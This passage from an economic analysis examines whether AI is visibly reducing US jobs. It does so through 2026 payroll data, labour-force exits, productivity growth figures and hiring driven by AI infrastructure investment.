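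Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that would be 4.5% of the jobs the trend implies, far below Patel's 25%. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three levels of disruption that Anthropic outlined for American jobs. Losing one in five white-collar jobs over four years would be easier to see, because it would mean about 130,000 fewer a month, eight times the average monthly loss since April 2023.

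Monthly job totals are too noisy to show small effects from AI. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026), and the government lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000. Unemployment fell because about 178,000 people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). If AI mainly prevents hiring, some people whom firms would have hired may stop looking for work, and the unemployment rate won't include them.

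Productivity, or output per hour worked, should eventually rise if firms automate a great deal. In nonfarm businesses it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The agency's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, raised the figure to 2.4%. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But late 2019 was three years before ChatGPT's release, and the average since 1947 is 2.2%. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to add only about half a point a year, and the December revision alone was 0.3 points.

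Building the infrastructure for AI also creates jobs. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, and construction firms added 8,000. If a plateau led investors to cut their spending, jobs like these would be among the first to go, possibly years before the slowdown visibly affected office work.
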